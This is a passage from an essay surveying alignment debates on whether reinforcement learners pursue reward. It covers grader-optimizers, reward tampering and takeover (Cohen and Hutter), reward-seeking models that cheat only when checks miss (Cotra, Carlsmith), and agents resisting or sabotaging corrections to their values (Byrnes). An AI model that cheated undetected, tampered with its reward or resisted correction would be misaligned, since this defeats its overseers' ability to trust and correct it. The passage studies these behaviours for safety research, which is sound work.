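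The alternative is an agent that wants diamonds and also evaluates plans, but only as a way of getting them. In Turner's example, someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan he would rate as most fun is a grader-optimizer, while someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not.

Turner also tells a story about two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. "Value-child" wants to do those things. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mental model of his mother would rate highly. The two act alike until evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans involving the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings. Once he is much smarter, he works out that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her give a rating of 10 million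 instead of the usual 8 or 9.

Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because evaluation-child already works that way. He uses a fixed model of his mother to rate the plans he imagines. He leaves his real mother alone and, unlike the agents that used the delusion box, doesn't falsify his observations. He still ends up at the blackboard, because he searches for the plan his model rates highest, and the model rates that one highest by mistake.

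### Choosing between a mine and a persuasive argument

To see how the two agents differ, suppose an agent knows how to open a mine that would produce 100 diamonds. It has also thought of simulating an extremely persuasive mind that would argue that running the simulation will lead to a million diamonds. The argument is bogus, but hearing it would convince the agent's evaluator.

| Plan | Diamonds the world model predicts | Evaluator's output after working through the plan |
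|---|---|---|
| Open the mine | 100 | 100 |
| Simulate the persuasive mind | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A grader-optimizer ranks the plans by the right-hand column and runs the simulation, even if it knows that no diamonds will result, because it isn't trying to get diamonds.

An agent that wants diamonds can stop earlier, when it has only an outline of the second plan. From the outline, its world model predicts that the simulation would push the evaluator's output up to a million but produce no diamonds. The agent applies its evaluator to this predicted outcome and gets 0, because it has no diamonds. The agent therefore never runs the simulation and opens the mine instead.

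This depends on foresight, because an agent that wants diamonds but doesn't see the trick coming will run the simulation too. The agent also has to be very sure that the argument is wrong. If it gives the argument a 1% chance of being right, the second plan is worth 10,000 diamonds on average, and it stays with the mine only if it puts the chance below 1 in 10,000. So it needs to treat an enormous promise as suspicious in itself.

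Turner accepts that agents of this kind can make serious mistakes. A commenter called tailcalled imagined value-child reading popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would help him concentrate, and asking a friend to operate. One value can also bias an agent's judgement of whether a plan serves another, as when a person who wants a golden laptop tells himself that buying it will help people by stimulating the economy. Turner claims only that an agent that wants diamonds has no motive to look for errors in its own judgement, whereas a grader-optimizer does.

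Byrnes restated the distinction in terms of an agent's world model. He thinks it is almost a tautology that people do what their internal evaluator favours, since that amounts to saying that they do what they feel motivated to do. But they can want different things within their world model. They may want diamonds, or they may want their own evaluator to produce a high output, which would make them something like hedonists. Turner replied that he had looked for a disagreement in the comment and hadn't found one.

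On this account, a current-value planner could be either kind of agent, depending on whether it uses its evaluator to judge the outcomes it predicts or wants a high output from the evaluator itself. An agent whose world model doesn't include its own evaluator can't want a high output from it, but its search can still find plans that the evaluator overrates.

### How hard the search pushes

Turner's case against grader-optimizers relies on a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of plans it considers. Suppose every plan would really produce 100 diamonds and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest estimate would be about 112 diamonds among five plans, 132 among 1,000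 and 149 among a million.

Errors like these grow slowly. The persuasive mind is a worse error, a rare plan whose score has nothing to do with diamonds, and a search through every possible plan is bound to include it. A known remedy is to move high estimates towards what is typical, but this helps only if the agent knows which estimates are unreliable. If it moves every estimate halfway to 100, the ranking stays the same and so does its choice. Turner expects a wide search to also find plans where the agent is wrong about which estimates are unreliable. He gave a probability of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

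He therefore wants agents that don't need a secure evaluator. In his view, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might pick up a piece on seeing it, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. That person would still value candy if they stopped salivating at the word. Turner argues that such a value isn't a quantity for the person to maximise, so it doesn't matter much if some bizarre input would activate it. The value also influences what the person thinks about next, so a reflective agent, one that can predict where its own thinking will lead, can avoid lines of thought that would mislead it.

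Turner illustrated this with a planner sketched in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five possible changes. Its world model predicts the consequences of a change, its diamond value scores them, and the planner keeps the first change that raises the score. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

Rohin Shah, whose group reported the experiment with the coloured spheres, thought this looked like an ordinary planner trying to maximise the output of a grader. Turner answered that where the proposed changes come from matters as well as how they are scored. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman score plans differently, but they also think of different plans. An agent rewarded in training for getting high outputs from a grader would readily think of studying how the grader works, while an agent rewarded for diamonds would mostly think about diamonds.

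Shah replied that in that case the agent's safety depends on its training history, which Turner's comparison had left out. This seems right, because the loop in Turner's sketch keeps any change that raises the score, whatever the reason. If the loop never settles on a fraudulent plan, either no such plan came up or the world model detected the fraud.

A commenter called DaemonicSigil made a similar objection in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In DaemonicSigil's example, an agent much like MuZero uses tree search to find the actions that score highest on a learned value function. If the function gives some bad outcomes very high values, the search will tend to find them, even if no part of the agent wants to be fooled. Charles Foster, who had given Turner feedback on his essays, objected that a planner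 is a tool that the rest of the agent uses for its own ends, and that a minimally reflective agent would not use it to search for flaws in its own values. But he was willing to say that the bare tree-search design optimises for its value function. Turner's defence therefore doesn't cover planners like MuZero, which don't predict how their own evaluators will go wrong.

The Go program KataGo, which also combines tree search with a learned value function, gives some evidence of how large such flaws can be. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a trained opponent that beat KataGo, even though KataGo was far better than any human in normal play. Human experts could use the same strategy to consistently beat many superhuman Go programs. Versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the weakness.

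This supports Turner's doubts that an evaluator can ever be made secure. It also suggests that a program with a serious flaw in its judgement can do extremely well until someone looks for the flaw, as he says of imperfect values. But the attack targeted the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the fault lay in the value function. Also, in Go, an opponent was looking for the flaw, whereas Turner and DaemonicSigil disagree about whether an agent's own planning would look for such flaws.

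### Cheap fakes

The persuasive mind is a trap the agent itself would regret falling into. DaemonicSigil thought the main danger was objects that the agent counts as diamonds but its designers don't. These fakes, called "Liemonds", take much less effort to make. Suppose the effort of opening the mine would instead produce 5,000 Liemonds, and the agent's concept of a diamond includes them as well as real diamonds.

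The agent now has three plans. It rejects the persuasive mind, as before. The mine scores 100 and the fakes score 5,000, so it makes fakes. Its world model correctly predicts 5,000 of the things that the agent values. Reflection doesn't help, because the agent finds nothing wrong with the plan. DaemonicSigil considered avoiding the first trap a minor victory, and saw getting the agent to prefer real diamonds as the core of the problem.

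Byrnes had made much the same point. If designers delegate to a grader, it may understand diamonds differently from them, and so may an agent that they instead give a value of its own. In his view, Turner's agent seems free of internal conflict only because Turner's account leaves out the designer, who would object.

Turner didn't accept that such a difference amounts to exploitation. He wrote that if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for ways to exploit that difference. He also thought that two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds however intelligent they became. These examples show that a small difference in values can be harmless, but not that the difference between diamonds and fakes would be, because there the agent's concept of a diamond includes fakes, which are worthless and cost a fiftieth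 as much.

Whether the agent would make fakes depends partly on whether it thinks of them. DaemonicSigil described one agent that gives every possible history of the world, h, a probability based on its utility U(h), and acts out whichever history it draws:

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ(h′) exp(U(h′)/T)

The smaller T is, the more strongly the agent favours high utility. With T at 1,000, it is about 134 (e^4.9) times as likely to draw a given history with 5,000 fakes as one with 100 diamonds from the mine. Foster agreed that this agent would need a utility function that is robust to every input, but he thought this was a bad way to plan and didn't expect capable agents to work like this.

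In his alternative, the agent gets its plans from a generator that has learned from what worked before. He compared this to drawing 10,000 pictures from a program that generates faces and keeping the five that an imperfect face detector scores highest. He was willing to bet that all five would show faces, even though the detector would give higher scores to some meaningless patterns. DaemonicSigil expected the same result but doubted that the comparison applied to the agent above.

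The protection also weakens as the agent considers more plans. If one in 10,000 of the generator's plans involves fakes, the chance of getting at least one such plan is about 0.2% among 20 plans and almost 100% among 100,000. Foster also argued, in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, that training would never have rewarded thoughts about making fakes in particular. DaemonicSigil thought a capable agent would generalise, so one that could think of opening a printing shop to make money could also think of counterfeiting.

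DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument, at least for an agent that keeps looking for cheaper methods. Foster himself says that the agent recognises diamonds by features such as their appearance and fine structure, and that a Liemond would pass. An engineer who tests cheap processes against those features will come across Liemonds without trying to cheat. Foster is right that an error in the agent's concept is not enough for this to happen. Ordinary work on diamonds must also be likely to turn up the fakes.

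Vivek Hebbar suggested a way for an agent to regard its own standards as mistaken. If its evaluator is meant to approximate some ideal set of values, the agent could conclude that the highest-scoring of all plans would probably turn out badly by that ideal, and so it might hesitate over Liemonds. Like the earlier designs that treat the intended reward as fixed but unknown, it would need a reliable source of evidence about the ideal. Turner rejected the idea as an account of people because he sees no ideal function behind their many learned influences.

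### Getting the value into the agent

Foster argued that Turner's approach requires fewer things to go right. With a grader-optimizer, developers have to make the agent care about the grader's output and also build a grader that the agent can't fool. With an agent that acts on values, they only have to make it care about diamonds. It would then use its own intelligence to avoid being deceived, since deception would leave it with fewer diamonds.

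Shah thought that meeting the first requirement still involved meeting the second. Turner proposes creating the value by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. If the agent holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera and the developers reward it by mistake, they are training it to value pictures of diamonds. Shah also asked why the mother should end up with value-child rather than a child who values difficult work and so signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

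*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research group FAR AI, supports Shah on this point. It considers AI systems that help to train or check another system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that provides the signal it is optimised for, and less likely to if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output. An agent that wants diamonds would have such an independent goal once training is over. During training, though, its reward comes from an evaluator, so it is more likely to exploit that evaluator.

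Even so, a grader-optimizer may need a better evaluator than an agent that acts on values. It will keep looking for flaws in its grader for as long as it runs, even after it has become far more intelligent, whereas an agent that acts on values needs good evaluations only while those values are forming. Shah conceded that dealing with 80% of the evaluation problem might be enough to instil a value, while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99%.

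He also pointed out that an agent with good values could later damage them, much as people might if they could edit their own brains. A good grader, he added, would reject any plan to make the agent more intelligent without improving the grader to match. But a grader-optimizer would obey that restriction only if no other plan could trick the grader into giving a higher rating.

How much imperfection a developing value can tolerate depends on the type of error. If the evaluator makes mistakes at random, no simple alternative to diamonds will explain the rewards better. If it always mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds, valuing whatever looks like a diamond will earn more reward than valuing diamonds, as in the earlier example of graders who shared a misconception. Foster's example of a success was an agent that people trained to do backflips by judging its attempts, without defining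 a backflip. This shows that approximate judgements can teach a skill, but not whether the agent was trying to do a backflip or to do what the judges would like, because the two were nearly the same in training.

Foster hoped that developers would learn to read an agent's reasoning well enough to reinforce only the right motives, even when they couldn't assess its plans. Shah said he would count this as a way of evaluating plans accurately. They eventually agreed that neither approach was obviously more promising, though Foster still leaned towards agents that act on values. If such good tools existed, he saw no reason to build an agent that wants high ratings and then rely on developers to keep it from cheating.

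Shah leaned slightly the other way, because developers don't fully know what they want an agent to value. A grader can leave open whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give its highest rating to a plan that helps people decide. An agent trained to value diamonds will keep favouring them unless later training changes its values.

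## 2022 to 2025: The case that capable agents will pursue reward after all

In the same year as Turner's essay, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter (the creator of AIXI) and Michael Osborne reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argues that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably seize control of whatever supplies its reward. Over the next three years, other people defended the view that agents maximise reward by pointing to how companies train language models, to planning, and to what researchers are trying to build.

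### Two explanations of the same rewards

Cohen and Hutter explained their argument in The Decoder by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The number is always accurate, so the designers don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing.

The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and two explanations fit everything it has seen. Reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Both explanations predict the evidence equally well, so the evidence can't change their relative probability. An agent that starts with even odds will still have even odds after a million days in which the two numbers match.

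The agent can test the explanations by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the first explanation. From then on, the agent will try to maximise the number the camera records, which it can do without improving the world.

A simple calculation shows when the test is worth running. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the camera explanation, r̄ the average reward per step from honest work, and m the number of steps left after the test. If the test costs one step's reward, and controlling the camera would bring a full reward of 1 per step, the agent gains by testing when

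p · m · (1 − r̄) > r̄

For r̄ = 0.5, any p above one in a million is enough with a million steps left, but p has to be above 0.2 with five steps left. Ring and Orseau's agent needed a probability of two thirds before it would rely on its delusion box, and they assumed that it had explored enough to reach that probability. Cohen and colleagues supply a reason to explore. The calculation leaves out the resources needed to gain control of the camera, which Cohen expects to be very large.

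### Six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions and says where some of them could fail. The last column of the table applies the six assumptions to a current-value planner such as the can-binning robot.

| Assumption | Where it could fail | Does a current-value planner break it? |
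|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning | No, it can know where reward comes from |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Agents designed to violate it | No, but information about reward may be worth nothing to it |
| 3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended | Chess | Yes, in Cohen's way of speaking |
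| 4. Testing is cheap | Agents that care only about the near future | No |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents sealed off from the world | No |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest it is possible to win | Cohen thinks this one is clear | No |

The can-binning robot could consider both explanations of its reward and give them even odds. But information is useful for a decision only if it might change it, and this robot ranks plans by how many cans they bin. Holding up the paper as a test would bin no cans, and neither result would change the robot's ranking, so it has no reason to run the test. It might still investigate its reward mechanism for another reason, such as to protect its liking for cans from further training.

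Cohen would say the same robot is convinced that reward comes from binning cans. He thinks that "the agent believes its reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent just wants to win at chess" mean the same thing. He prefers the first wording because it makes clear how strong a bias the agent would need.

The two descriptions imply different behaviour when the agent receives new evidence. If a piece of paper fell in front of the camera, an agent that was merely very confident in the intended explanation would see that explanation refuted and switch to the other. A current-value planner would carry on as before, like the can-binning robot after someone tells it about the button.

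The strength of the initial bias depends on the task. Under AIXI's weighting, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, so an explanation that takes 30 more bits to state starts out about a billion times less likely. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than an explanation that involves a planet with a computer simulating chess games. A rational chess program would therefore never test the second explanation. But an agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera explanation takes few extra bits to state.

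The podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would have to receive this message somehow, perhaps when someone presses a button. The camera explanation then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless the button is pressed", which is only a little longer and still fits. He thought it worth studying whether designers could add enough complications to make the agent dismiss this explanation.

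Everitt and colleagues see no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not exploit its reward process, so they agree with Cohen about such agents. Their first remedy is to score the future by the present reward function. That would not help here, because the sheet of paper falsifies an input to that function, much like the pictures of diamonds on the camera lens.

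### Why control would have to last

The later assumptions explain how a harmless experiment could end in catastrophe. Once the agent has concluded that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it tries to keep the camera showing a 1 for as long as possible. Comets, cosmic rays and people could all interfere. Using more energy might cut the risk of failure from one in a million to one in ten million, and nothing in the agent's objective penalises using energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with people for all available energy, leaving none for growing food. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether policymakers could write laws to stop anyone from deploying such an agent.

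One of the hosts thought it would be much easier for an agent to edit its own memory so that the reward always read 1. Cohen agreed that it might do this, but said people would notice and switch it off, so the edit would bring lasting reward only if the agent could also stop them. An agent too weak to stop them would have no reason to tamper where anyone could see. He therefore doubts that the argument has a milder version for weaker agents. The argument is also hard to test, because a weak reward maximiser and a well-meaning agent would both leave the camera alone while people were watching.

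Other AI systems might not help to guard the camera. If those systems also want reward, a much more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Again, the offer wouldn't tempt systems that wanted something else.

### Cohen's reply to Turner

The hosts also put Turner's argument to Cohen, who asked them to imagine an agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in its first few attempts at each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Any such observation has a physical source that the agent could interfere with. A chat assistant that learns what to do from hearing "perfect, that's great" could likewise look for other ways to get those words into its microphone. Cohen also finds it hard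 to believe that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

He is right that a useful general agent must often learn its goal as it goes. The network with memory described earlier does this when it switches levers after a few unrewarded pulls. But an agent can use an observation as evidence about its goal without wanting the observation itself. A new employee reads the manager's emails to find out what to do, and forging an email that praises the work would not help the employee learn what the manager wants. The video game agent could want to win each game and read the score only to find out how. If it had no way to fake the score in training, wanting to win and wanting a high score would have earned the same reward, and which of the two it wants depends on the bias that the third assumption rules out.

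Cohen treats goal misgeneralisation, such as that seen in CoinRun, as a limit on an agent's abilities. On this view, when the star in a game moves from the right-hand side to the left, a capable agent should try whichever goal seems more plausible and update immediately on the result. This assumes that the agent still receives rewards and uses them to choose. The agent among the coloured spheres kept following its bad guide even though it still received rewards.

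He has a stronger answer to the comparison with evolution. Evolution selects only on lives people have lived, and sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved a response to them. A training algorithm with a world model can train a policy on imagined situations before they happen, so it could remove such gaps much faster. But something still has to score those situations. A reward model trained only on honest work might give a covered camera a low score, in which case the extra training would strengthen the honest policy.

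### An aim that fits every task

Cohen's argument assumes an agent that already plans for reward, or at least treats reward as evidence about its goal. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave reasons to expect ordinary training to produce such an agent. She considered a very capable model that understands how its training works. A company trains it with human feedback on a wide range of tasks and takes no special countermeasures. Because graders have biases and make mistakes, the model would lose some reward by always being honest and helpful, whereas it would earn the most on every task by working out what the graders will score highly and doing that.

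Punishing bad behaviour does not remove this advantage. Suppose cheating adds 1 to a task's score if undetected and subtracts 5 if caught, and checks catch 90% of cheating. A model that always cheats averages 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4 per task, and an honest model gets 0. A model that can tell when the checks will miss its cheating, and cheats only then, averages 0.1. Catching 99% reduces its average to 0.01, which is still more than the honest model gets. The penalties are as consistent with a rule against getting caught as with a rule against cheating.

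Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, examined this possibility in a 2023 report on AI systems that fake good behaviour. He described a model that values reward for its own sake, but only within the episode, the period over which training directly pushes the model to earn reward. He distinguished it from a schemer, which seeks reward in training to gain power later. Both would try to score well on every task, so developers can't tell from high scores which one they have.

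Pursuing reward within the episode is also a simple goal, because it applies unchanged to coding, poetry and customer service, even where the grader is wrong. A model that aimed to do each task well would need to learn exceptions for the grader's mistakes to get the same score.

Much of this argument is persuasive for models that know a lot about their graders, but it does not show that they would pursue the reward signal in particular. Wanting the reward number, wanting the grader's approval and wanting to satisfy the written scoring rules all earn the same reward if the three agree in training, but only the first would lead an agent to overwrite the number. "Get reward" is also harder to carry out than to write down, because the model has to work out what each grader will like. A habit that handles most tasks directly may be easier for a network to learn, even if it scores slightly lower.

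An agent may also pursue a high score without valuing it for its own sake. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical in which aliens train a captive human to predict alien text and perform brain surgery after each mistake. They carelessly leave the answers in view, and the human copies them because a high score ends the surgery. One commenter objected that the human brought values into training, whereas an AI starts without any. This objection is weaker for language models, which have learned a lot about human motives from text before reinforcement learning begins.

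The commenter and the essay's writer also disagreed about how easily training would lead to cheating. The commenter expected it only if a way to cheat lay almost directly in the path of training, since gradient descent strengthens what already works and doesn't search for other sources of reward. The writer, who had worked in computer security, thought a roughly human-level agent could easily cheat at training as people actually implement it.

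Carlsmith's limit to a single episode also matters for Cohen's catastrophe. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little time for experiments and even less for taking over the world. Cohen favours short horizons for this reason, but warns that if the agent can break the clock, the designers need to worry about how long that takes, which may be much less time than a takeover. He would put the agent in a sealed room with the person who gives the rewards, and end the episode before the door opens. The agent might still manipulate that person, but it would have no stake in anything that happened outside afterwards.

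### The objection from planning

*Reward is not the optimization target* covers model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argued that this focus makes the post largely irrelevant, because people and other capable agents plan.

Branwen and Turner disagreed even about AlphaZero. Turner said he would call reward AlphaZero's target if most of its power came from searching over the reward itself. But its search relies on a learned evaluator, so he thought its target might instead be something that had gone along with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces.

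Branwen replied that with enough search the program would reach the end of every line of play, and errors in the value function would no longer affect its moves. On this view the network is only a cache that reduces the amount of search needed. Branwen also observed that Go programs of this type give up territory to make a win safer when they are ahead and take large risks when they are behind. They do this because their reward depends only on whether they win, not on the margin.

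Branwen is right about unlimited search, but no real program comes close to it. A game with 30 legal moves at each turn and 80 turns has about 10¹¹⁸ possible lines of play, and AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. The safe play of a leading Go program shows that its value function has learned to predict wins, as it was trained to do. Even unlimited search would find the best result under the rules in the program, so a change to the reward mechanism would not affect how AlphaZero or MuZero plays until someone retrained it.

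Branwen's other argument, that a model-free training method can produce a network that plans, is more damaging to Turner's position. Evolution has no model of the world, yet it produced people who have one, so a simple training method need not produce a simple network. If designers also told the network with memory which lever would give reward, it could learn to use that information and would then switch levers without a single failure, as a reward maximiser can. But once a planner has solved the problem, a designer could also replace it with a simple rule, such as switching after five failures, that doesn't calculate future reward.

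Some methods do search explicitly for high reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Expert iteration then trains the language model to imitate the chosen answers, and repeats the process. Suppose one answer in 100 exploits a flaw in the reward model and always gets the top score. The best of 16 answers will exploit the flaw 15% of the time. If the language model learns to match that rate exactly, the best of 16 in the next round will exploit it 92% of the time.

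So two rounds can produce behaviour close to what a reward maximiser would choose. The selection step maximises the reward model's score, but the language model may only have learned a habit of writing the kind of answers that score well. The output is a problem either way. But predicting what the model would do after the flaw is fixed, or after it finds a way to reach its own reward process, requires knowing whether it learned to maximise reward or only learned the habit.

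Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, argued that an agent will maximise reward if it chooses by estimated future reward and estimates it accurately, and that a model-free system could end up doing the same if it generalises well enough. He thinks people already maximise reward, though badly, and that more rational people do it better.

People who would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect simulated experiences seem to be a counterexample. Herd argues that they refuse because they vividly imagine the pain they would cause their families, and so predict a strongly negative reward. But they would feel none of that pain once inside the machine, so an accurate forecast of their own reward would favour going in. Herd has therefore described a current-value planner, someone who judges an imagined future by present values.

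Another participant doubted that rationality brings people much closer to maximising reward, since many highly capable people sacrifice their own pleasure for what they value most. Herd wasn't confident that his view of wireheading would apply to the AI systems people actually build. He expected that an agent would need a lot of planning before it could wirehead safely, and that its other motives would influence that planning.

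### What researchers select for

Even if training doesn't make an agent want reward, researchers want agents that earn it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that researchers keep the algorithms and network designs that reach high reward with less computing power and data, and across more kinds of task. This selection continues from one project to the next, so it could favour designs that make agents better at maximising reward.

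The writer also expects that, in the cheese maze used by Langosco and colleagues, a policy trained with Dreamer would look more like a maximiser of the reward function than the original agents did. Dreamer learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. Its makers worked hard to make it earn high reward in many settings, whereas Langosco and colleagues only needed a method good enough to produce agents to study. The essay reports no test of this prediction.

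Turner agreed that the point was worth making, but he had already considered it and concluded that the pressure from researchers was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. He was interested in betting on the prediction about Dreamer.

His estimate is plausible if researchers are only choosing among finished designs. Picking the best of 1,000 designs provides about ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), far too little to specify an agent's motives in detail. But a single choice can matter a lot if it gives the agent a planner, a memory or access to its past rewards.

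Researchers also don't keep every agent that scores highly. If an agent scored well by overwriting its reward, they would treat this as a bug and fix it. Their selection therefore favours agents that earn reward in the intended way in the researchers' tests, along with any that cheat without being noticed. This is a much stronger reason to expect future agents to go for the coin wherever it lies than to expect them to want the reward it brings.

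### Words, algorithms and facts about training

A commenter on the same essay distinguished two things an agent might maximise: something like the reward function it trained on, and the number its reward mechanism delivers. An agent that fetches the coin from any part of any level maximises the first, and it would have no interest in a button that delivered the number directly. "Reward is the optimization target" can describe either, which causes some of the disagreement. Branwen and Turner's dispute about AlphaZero comes mostly from this ambiguity, since they would predict the same moves. Turner's own definition can't settle their dispute, because it depends on a choice between reward and the task, and no chess move brings reward without winning.

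Other disagreements are about the algorithm. Turner's argument from credit assignment applies to policies that training adjusts directly, whereas Cohen's applies to agents that form hypotheses about their reward and plan far ahead to get more of it. Both can be right about the agents they describe, but they disagree about which kind the most capable systems will be. A developer can partly decide this by choosing how far ahead the agent plans, what scores its plans, and whether it sees its rewards after training.

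The remaining disagreements are empirical. Cohen's third assumption is about which explanation of reward a network learns first and how strongly the network favours it. Cotra's argument depends on how often graders err and how well a model can predict their errors. Herd's depends on whether an evaluator trained on ordinary rewards will generalise correctly to tampering. The useful evidence on these questions comes from agents that understand how their reward works and have a chance to get it without doing the task.

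## 2021 to 2026: Would an agent correct its own value function?

Any learned evaluator will contain mistakes, and developers might hope that a capable agent would find and fix them. Whether the agent has a reason to do so depends on how it uses the evaluator. A reward maximiser treats its value estimates as predictions of reward. Wrong predictions lead to worse plans and less reward, so it has a reason to correct them. A current-value planner judges a proposed correction by its existing values, which may rate the correction as a loss.

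### Cans and newspapers

Suppose the tidying robot has 15 minutes, enough to bin either 15 cans or 30 newspapers. Its evaluator scores every binned item 1, but the reward function gives 1 for a can and 0 for a newspaper. Before the robot starts, its developers offer to correct the evaluator so that it scores newspapers 0. The robot can predict what it would do with and without the correction.

| Evaluator | What the robot bins | Reward | Score by its present values |
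|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 30 newspapers | 0 | 30 |
| Corrected | 15 cans | 15 | 15 |

A reward maximiser would give up almost 15 in reward to get the correction, whereas a current-value planner would give up as much as 15, by its own scoring, to prevent it. If disabling the update took five minutes, a robot that plans by its current values would still have time to bin 20 newspapers, which it values more than 15 cans. It would break even if disabling it took seven and a half minutes.

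The reward maximiser checks for a mistake only if it suspects one. Suppose it is certain that cans bring reward and 90% confident that newspapers do. If it starts on the newspapers without checking, it expects a reward of 27. Checking first lets it switch to cans if newspapers bring no reward, which raises the expected reward by 1.5, to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 15 = 28.5. An agent with no doubts wouldn't check first, although the missing rewards would soon give it reason to suspect a mistake.

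The planner can resist only if it knows about the training and foresees the effects. A planner that ignores future changes to its aims, like the TI-ignoring agent described earlier, expects to bin 30 newspapers either way and doesn't mind the correction. If the robot doesn't understand its training at all, the correction may be over before it could do anything. For example, if each unrewarded newspaper lowers the score for newspapers by a tenth of its current value, the score is 0.48 after seven newspapers. The robot can bin newspapers twice as fast as cans, but at that score cans are the better use of its time, so it switches to cans after three and a half minutes.

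### What the agent can fix by itself

A current-value planner still has good reasons to fix many of its mistakes. If it expects newspapers in a cupboard and finds books, it changes its plan without changing what it values. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes points out that a planner can also imagine a course of events, notice that its value function and reward model disagree about it, and adjust one to match the other. If the robot assigns a value of 1 to each newspaper but only 20 to a finished pile of 30, it can tell that at least one of these figures is wrong.

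Checks like this make the robot's estimates consistent with each other, but not with reward. The robot could raise the pile's value to 30 or lower each newspaper's to two thirds, but it would still overvalue newspapers. Byrnes argues that only the updating process, which responds to actual rewards, can systematically shift the planner's desires towards particular things in the world. Even if the robot correctly predicted that newspapers bring no reward, it would have no more reason to call this a mistake in its values than the can-binning robot had when it learned about the button.

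Even training won't fix the mistake if the reward depends on the same faulty judgement. Byrnes expects true rewards, such as feedback from people, to be rare and expensive, and he likes the idea of rewards that combine outside information with the agent's own learned predictions. But if the robot's recognition system mistakes folded newspapers for cans, a reward calculated from its output will be given for newspapers. The reward will then match the evaluator's score, leaving no error for training to correct.

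### Sabotaging the updates, or wanting them

Byrnes expects a planner that understands its updating process to sabotage it, by default, as soon as it can. Whatever the planner wants, it will usually get more of it if its future self wants the same thing. He compares this with his own attitude to the parts of his brain that can change his desires. He wouldn't mind if they made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if they gradually made him stop loving his children.

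The newspaper robot can't protect its values by avoiding the experiences that would change them, because every newspaper it bins brings a lower reward than its value function predicts. It would have to stop the updates or make the reward match its values, for example by rewiring the mechanism to give a reward of 1 per newspaper. That would be the kind of tampering Pope had in mind, even though the robot has no interest in reward. An observer could easily mistake the robot for a reward maximiser, but a reward maximiser would have set the reward as high as it could.

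Developers could try to keep the agent from finding out about the updating process, or protect the process with computer security. Byrnes thinks it is more promising to build an agent that wants the updates to continue. A precisely chosen reward function might produce this desire, but he suspects developers would need tools for reading the agent's thoughts to get the rewards right. With such tools, they could instead find the concept of continued updating in the agent's world model and set its desirability very high by hand.

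The value an agent must place on continued updating depends on how much it would lose by accepting a correction. The newspaper robot would accept its correction if it valued continued updating at more than 15. Over an eight-hour day, it would lose 480 by accepting the same correction. A fixed bonus might therefore keep an agent cooperative on small jobs but not on large ones.

Developers may not want the updates to go on forever either. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that too much updating tends to fit an agent's desires to the reward function's errors as well as its intended content. If the reward includes human feedback, the agent might kidnap people's families to force them to give good ratings. Switching off all updates after a fixed time could prevent this, but he thinks that is too crude and that more targeted interventions might work better.

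Resistance to correction isn't always bad. If the developers wanted the newspapers binned but forgot to reward this, a robot that kept its current values would serve them better than one that accepted the update.

### Learning to defer to explicit reasoning

An agent might also revise its scores by learning to trust its own reasoning about what it wants. A commenter raised this possibility in an online exchange with Byrnes. In Byrnes's model of the brain, one part proposes thoughts, including plans and their predicted consequences, and the value function scores them. The commenter suspected that a simple value function would be bad at judging abstract plans and might learn to rely on the judgments of the part that proposes them.

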